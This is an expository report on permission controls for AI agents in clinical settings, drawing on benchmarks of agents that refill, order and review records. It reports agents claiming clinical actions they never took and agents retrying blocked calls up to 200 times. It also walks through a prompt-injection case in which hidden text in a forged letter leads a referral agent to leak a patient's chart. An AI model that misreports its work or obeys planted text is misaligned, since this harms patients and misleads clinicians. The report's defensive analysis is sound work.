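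Even a moderate under-grant rate for an agent would create a lot of work. At Noyan's 23%, a clinic with 50,000 requests a year would have 11,500 that lacked a permission, or about 46 per working day. At five minutes each, handling them would take a nurse around 960 hours a year. A rate of 10%, the limit in Noyan's standard, would still mean 5,000 requests and over 400 hours. A fixed permission list for refills alone should do much better, because staff can test it against past requests and correct it.

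### What an agent can do after a refusal

The simplest response is for the agent to stop and pass the task to a person. This works for refills because the clinic already has nurses who handle them, provided the agent says what it could not do. The agent also has to stop completely, because otherwise it might lose access to kidney results and go ahead without them. This is one reason for the gate to require both reads before a draft.

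When refused, many agents first try again. Tiffany and colleagues return each refusal to the agent with an explanation, so that it can correct itself without bothering the user. On the longer tasks, one model resolved 84% of refusals within a single retry. On AgentDojo's short tasks, agents followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Most of those refusals blocked the change the user wanted, so the agent had no other route and either repeated the call or gave up. On the longer tasks, agents that lacked a tool they thought they needed sometimes kept trying until they reached a limit of 200 retries, which is much higher than a clinic would want.

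Some refusals came from trivial mismatches in names. One policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database entry was "London Luxury". A policy written for lisinopril could fail the same way if the record used the brand name Zestril. Retrying won't fix this kind of error, but a person can see at once what went wrong.

The agent can also ask someone for permission. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the server prompts the user to approve a specific action, such as transferring $301 to a named account, whereas conventional systems would request permission for transfers in general. A clinic could ask, "May the agent read the cardiology letter of 3 March for this patient?" The question should go to someone who is allowed to open the letter, because otherwise that person could use the agent to get around their own access limits. The clinic would also have to keep such questions rare, because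 people quickly tire of approving them.

An approval could then grant temporary permissions. In elastic least privilege, the owner's approval covers only the permissions listed in the request, applies only to that task and session, and expires automatically. For the cardiology letter, this might mean ten minutes of read access to one document, with the agent, the approver and the reason recorded in the log. The EHR or tool server should enforce the limit. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of agent security in healthcare, warns that a signed-in user can bypass checks in the client software by intercepting its requests.

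### Whether an agent should have an override

A temporary grant still needs someone's approval. An override would let the agent open the record before any review, as break-the-glass access does for staff, with the review to follow.

The best argument for an override is that it could reduce the agent's total access. Suppose one request in 20 needs the clinicians' notes. Adding the notes to the agent's standing permissions would expose them during all 50,000 requests a year, while an override would expose them during about 2,500. An override also helps when nobody is available, such as at 3 a.m., and the clinic can use its log to see where the standing permissions are too narrow. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that when an agent repeatedly needs the same extra permission, the owner should consider adding it to the standing permissions.

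But an agent is poorly placed to judge an emergency. A nurse who breaks the glass can usually see the patient or speak to a colleague, while the agent may have only a message that the matter is urgent. An attacker can write that message, and the weaker models in *Accessed, never disclosed* often accepted unverified claims of approval. Many models in the tests by Parkinson and colleagues also turned to powerful tools after a temporary error, and an override would give the agent another such tool.

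Reviewing overrides later would not deter an agent, which would already have read the notes. At three minutes each, reviewing 2,500 overrides a year would also take staff 125 hours.

Software could check for the emergency itself. The review *Health Information System Role-Based Access Control Current Security Trends and Challenges* describes a proposal by Khan and Sakamura that stores emergency conditions with a record's permissions and considers them when issuing an access token. For an agent, those conditions should rely on data that neither the agent nor the person who sent the message can write, such as a critical potassium result from the laboratory or a patient's admission to the emergency department.

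The refill agent has little need for an override. Its requests are seldom emergencies, it can return them to a nurse, and the clinic can route urgent ones to the on-call service. The case is stronger for an agent that monitors critical laboratory results overnight, because lack of access to a medication list could delay treatment. A hospital could let that agent open one patient's list for ten minutes once the laboratory system flags the result, and page the on-call doctor at the same time. The override should cover reading only, since the doctor who answers the page can place any new order.

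## Harm that remains possible within the permitted actions

Permissions limit what an agent can do and on whose record, but they don't make its decisions clinically sound. Suppose the refill agent reads a potassium result of 5.9 as 4.9 and drafts another three months of lisinopril. Every call is in its action table, concerns the right patient and copies the right dose, so the gate allows them all. The draft is still dangerous because lisinopril can raise the patient's potassium further.

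### Orders that change from run to run

Much of the evidence about agents that place orders comes from one simulated record system. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) combines the de-identified records of about 100 patients with 300 tasks written by physicians, such as finding a laboratory value, recording a measurement or ordering a drug. An agent has nine functions for reading and writing records, and up to eight rounds to finish each task.

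MedAgentBench measures the orders an agent tries to place, because its server never saves what the agent writes. The test software only checks that it can parse the order, then returns a success message to the agent. A grader scores the transcript afterwards. The agent normally gets one attempt at each task.

In *Same Patient, Different Order* (September 2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues tested whether an agent would place the same order if nothing changed. They took 50 tasks, ten from each of the five groups that can involve writing to the record. They ran each task five times at both a low and a higher randomness setting on each of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, for a total of 1,000 runs. The table counts tasks, and every row after the first covers only tasks in which the agent placed an order at least once.

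| | Qwen, low | Qwen, higher | Llama, low | Llama, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order in any run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order placed in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail mark changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

In 22 of Llama's 43 tasks at the higher setting, the orders differed between runs but the benchmark failed every run, so the score hid the change in behaviour. Some differences were technical, as agents sometimes sent an order to the wrong address on the server. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent a test order there, the server rejected it, although the benchmark had told the agents that such orders succeeded.

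These models passed only 18% to 31% of runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed that agents fail inconsistently, but found no task that an agent passed every time while changing what it ordered. GPT-4.1 completes 91% of the tasks with a later version of the agent software, which also removes the handwritten server requests that caused many of the failures.

A clinic can still use the method by running each test request several times and comparing the drafts. The refill agent's drafts should differ very little, because its tool copies the drug and dose from an existing prescription. But the agent could draft a refill on one run and do nothing on the next. Permission limits can't force it to act, so the queue software should alert a nurse when a request ends with neither a draft nor a handover.

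### Whether a second model notices a wrong order

A hospital might ask another language model to review the agent's work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested this in November by starting with 193 correct MedAgentBench runs and inserting one error at a time, which produced 416 faulty runs. Six open models judged the correct and faulty versions separately. Ghafouri scored them on paired discrimination:

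Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of matching correct runs flagged)

A judge that flags every run scores zero. Judges shown only the agent's final answer scored about zero too, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. When judges also saw the agent's tool calls, the EHR's responses and the agent's reasoning, the average score (Δ) rose to 0.75. The EHR's responses helped a great deal, but the reasoning did not improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported results by 0.18. A reviewer should therefore see what the EHR returned, and may do better without the agent's reasoning.

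The table compares the judges with a checker built from fixed rules. The last column is a judgement about whether the refill agent's limits would prevent the same kind of error.

| Inserted error | Runs | Caught by rules | Caught by most judges | Would the refill agent's limits prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | Yes, if the request names the right patient |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% | Yes, the tool copies the dose |
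| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% | Yes, the tool copies the unit |
| Wrong drug, test or referral code | 60 | 0% | 100% | Yes, the tool copies the drug |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% | Yes, the gate requires both reads |
| Order, or lack of one, that contradicts a result | 60 | 100% | 85% | No |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% | No |
| Result misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% | No |

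By this count, narrow permissions would prevent five of the eight kinds of error, or 236 of the 416 faulty runs. That share does not reflect how often each error happens in practice, because Ghafouri chose how many of each to insert. An agent that set doses itself would lose much of this protection and would need a dose check that compares units as well as numbers, since software that reads only the "40" cannot distinguish 40 mg from 40 mEq.

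The rules and a majority of the judges together caught 97% of the errors. That is probably a best case, because every correct run had to pass the rule checker before Ghafouri used it, and each faulty run contained only one error. MedGemma, the only judge model trained on medical data, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. A maximum-dose rule is a better safeguard against those overdoses than review by another model.

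Misreported results were the hardest to catch. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the explanation included the fact that the reported value contradicted the record. In the potassium example, the simplest remedy is to have the approval screen fetch the number directly from the laboratory system. A fixed rule could also block a lisinopril draft when the latest potassium is above the clinic's limit.

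If 1% of drafts contained an error at a clinic that produces 50,000 a year, the strongest judge would catch about 425 of the 500 wrong drafts and raise roughly 1,275 false alarms, so only a quarter of its warnings would be correct. Staff could probably handle the resulting seven or so warnings per working day. But the other 75 wrong drafts would reach a clinician without a warning, and some clinicians might take the lack of a warning as a sign that the draft is correct.

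The limit on patients depends on the clinic identifying the right patient at the start. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology* describes a study by Klang and colleagues in which agents coded visits correctly but wrote them into the wrong patients' records. The agents almost never noticed when one digit of a record number had changed. If the clinic opened a request under the wrong patient, a one-patient token would confine the agent to the wrong chart. Software can reduce this risk by matching a second identifier, such as the date of birth, before the agent starts.

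### Wrong conclusions from permitted reading

MedAgentBench tasks are short. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 longer ones, built from real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties and require an average of 27 tool calls. Its server saves what agents write, so the graders can check whether an order exists. Each task has several checkpoints, 670 across all tasks, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all the checkpoints in that task.

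GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts. Its success therefore varied between runs, as it did for the much weaker models in the repeated-runs study. The tests date from May 2026 and current models would probably score higher, so the kinds of failure are more useful to a hospital than the scores.

| Kind of failure | What went wrong | Share of failed checkpoints, 12-model average | Share for GPT-5.5 |
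|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | Wrong or incomplete interpretation or decision | 50.4% | 42.5% |
| Action execution | Wrong or missing order | 18.8% | 19.4% |
| Documentation | Note lacked something important or contained unsafe advice | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Data retrieval | Agent did not find or report the data it needed | 12.4% | 10.0% |

These shares show that many failures happen after an agent has obtained the right data through permitted calls. The shares depend partly on how many checkpoints of each kind the benchmark contains, so they are not evidence that reasoning is harder than retrieval.

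In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the case of a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because the signal from the pituitary gland is weak. The agent retrieved the relevant records but concluded that the adrenal glands themselves had failed, and it recommended fludrocortisone, which her condition does not call for and which can cause high blood pressure and low potassium. Its written plan also mentioned an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never ordered one.

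A ban on placing orders would not have stopped any of this, since the bad advice was in a text file and the referral was missing. Missing orders were also the main type of action failure when Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents wrote the right action in the note but did not create the order. A clinician who reads "urgent referral to cardiology" in a finished plan may well assume somebody has sent it. Software can compare the plan with the orders in the record and list any missing orders, while the clinician checks the reasoning.

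These errors depend more on the choice of model than on the permissions. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that talk to patients, the leading agents passed 97% to 99% of conversations on clinical safety, while the weakest failed about one in six. Some weak agents claimed to have taken clinical actions without making the matching tool calls, but the strongest rarely did. Human review can still help. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026), three clinicians did substantially better than the models on the same records, including at judging the patient's condition and choosing what to do.

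A short list of permitted actions reduces the number of clinical judgements an agent can get wrong. The refill agent could not prescribe fludrocortisone to this patient, because it can only copy existing prescriptions and she has none for that drug. It can still draft a renewal for a drug she should stop taking, but it writes only one draft per drug requested, so the mistake is limited to one prescription for one patient until a clinician reviews it.

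### Permissions that combine across agents

A hospital that reviews each agent's permissions separately can miss what several agents could do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, July 2026) identifies two ways this happens. An agent with no access to sensitive data may be able to approve another agent's access. An agent can also influence how other agents use their permissions by writing something they read. Noyan's prohibited combinations would not catch either case if each agent held only half of a dangerous pair.

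Suppose a hospital has a referral agent and a release agent. The referral agent reads letters from outside clinics, writes requests to a queue, and sends records once it has approval. The release agent reads the queue and the hospital's release policy, then approves or refuses each request. It cannot open a chart or send anything, so its permissions look harmless.

A referral agent and a release agent can together give an attacker a patient's chart while both stay within their permissions. Suppose the attacker sends a letter that appears to come from a cardiologist, with hidden text that tells the referral agent to request the full chart and state that the patient has consented. The referral agent copies this into the queue, the release agent approves the request because it meets the policy, and the referral agent sends the chart to the attacker.

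Parisel calls it decision manipulation when an agent that needs approval can influence the agent that gives it. The model also flags cases in which an approver can influence the agent it authorises, and cases in which linked agents together reach areas the hospital wants to keep apart, such as psychiatric notes and marketing.

To find these cases, Parisel draws a map of which agents can influence which others. Agent *V* has a link to agent *U* if *V* can write something that *U* can read, or if the two can message each other, and if their influence potential reaches a threshold θ. When the agents share a queue or file, the potential is the greatest distance between any place where *V* can write and any place where *U* can read. The distance between two different places is:

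*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

*D* is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both places, with the whole hospital at depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with sensitivity. *d*, which Parisel calls a "compositional blast radius", measures how far apart two actions are in the organisation, not how much damage they could do.

The referral agent sends records from cardiology, while the release policy belongs to administration. The smallest unit that contains both is the hospital, so *D* is 0. With *F* at 1.75 for confidential records, the distance is 1.75 × ½ = 0.875. This is well above the 0.219 threshold in Parisel's business example, so the map includes the link and the test flags the pair.

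Now suppose everything the two agents use belongs to one department, two levels below the hospital. *D* is 2, the distance falls to 1.75 × 1/32 = 0.055, and the link disappears from the map. The test no longer flags the pair, although the attack works as before. Parisel leaves the threshold to the organisation, and a hospital would be wise to set it at zero wherever one agent can approve another's access.

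Parisel acknowledges other gaps in the model. It ignores the order and timing of events, puts reading a record and deleting it at zero distance from each other, and needs an accurate map of the hospital's data and approval rules. Parisel presents it as an addition to least privilege and demonstrates it on an invented company, so nobody yet knows how many false warnings it would produce in a hospital.

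The release agent should base its decision on records that the referral agent cannot write, such as a referral signed by a clinician and an entry in the consent register. Monitoring can also look for suspicious sequences that separate checks on each call would miss, such as an outside letter followed by a request for a full chart and an approval seconds later. If the referral agent could send only the documents named in a signed referral, the same trick would at worst release those documents instead of the whole chart.

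Adding a new agent can create such a link even if the existing agents stay the same. When the refill agent returns a request to a nurse, it writes a short note in the refill queue. If the clinic later adds a scheduling agent that reads the queue, text from a patient's message could reach that agent through the note. The clinic should review the links between agents each time it adds an agent.

### Identifiers in free text

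Limits by data type can fail because clinicians mix different types of data in their notes. A note about knee pain may contain a daughter's phone number and an HIV result. An agent that can read notes but not contact details or laboratory results will still see some of both. Structured records can also contain free text, such as the free-text field in a MedAgentBench referral order.

Liu and colleagues had to remove identifying details from the patient records they prepared for PhysicianBench. In the structured fields, they replaced names, birth dates, addresses, phone numbers and record numbers with invented ones. The notes needed a separate process, in which language models inside a secure Stanford system removed the identifiers and then rewrote the text in a different style. A hospital could put similar software between its notes and an agent, but rewriting might change a clinical detail,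 and removing a patient's age could hide something that affects the dose.

AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, can add false identifiers. *One note in three* (2026) examined three of these products and found about 49 distinct errors involving invented identity, spread over 34 consultations. One note described a patient who had given his name as John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman". Another named a patient "Gemzar", after a chemotherapy drug that nobody had mentioned. The products had no patient record to draw on, so scribes built into an EHR should make fewer such errors. Still, software that removes only the patient's registered name would leave an invented one in place. An agent also should not use a note to confirm whose chart it has open.

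The same study found a medication list in which the scribe had replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. An agent permitted to read that list would get incorrect information. The refill agent could not renew the nifedipine, because its tool requires an active, signed prescription, but an agent that checks for drug interactions could be misled.

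The refill agent avoids most of this problem because it has no access to notes. An agent that summarises charts needs them, so the hospital has to rely more on other controls. It can limit the agent to one patient and to recent notes from relevant departments, and auditors can check a sample of summaries for details that the task did not need. The limit to one patient is especially valuable because, when a limit on data types fails, the agent may access too much information about that patient and perhaps a relative, but not about the other 7,999 patients in the clinic.

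Auditing creates another copy of the free text. Bellibatlu and colleagues kept the patient data that had entered their transcripts because nobody could audit the agents' behaviour without it. A hospital that stores full transcripts will collect names, diagnoses and passages from notes in its logs, where the EHR's limits on data types no longer apply. The hospital can keep a short record of every call for routine review and store the full text separately, let fewer people read it, and delete it sooner.
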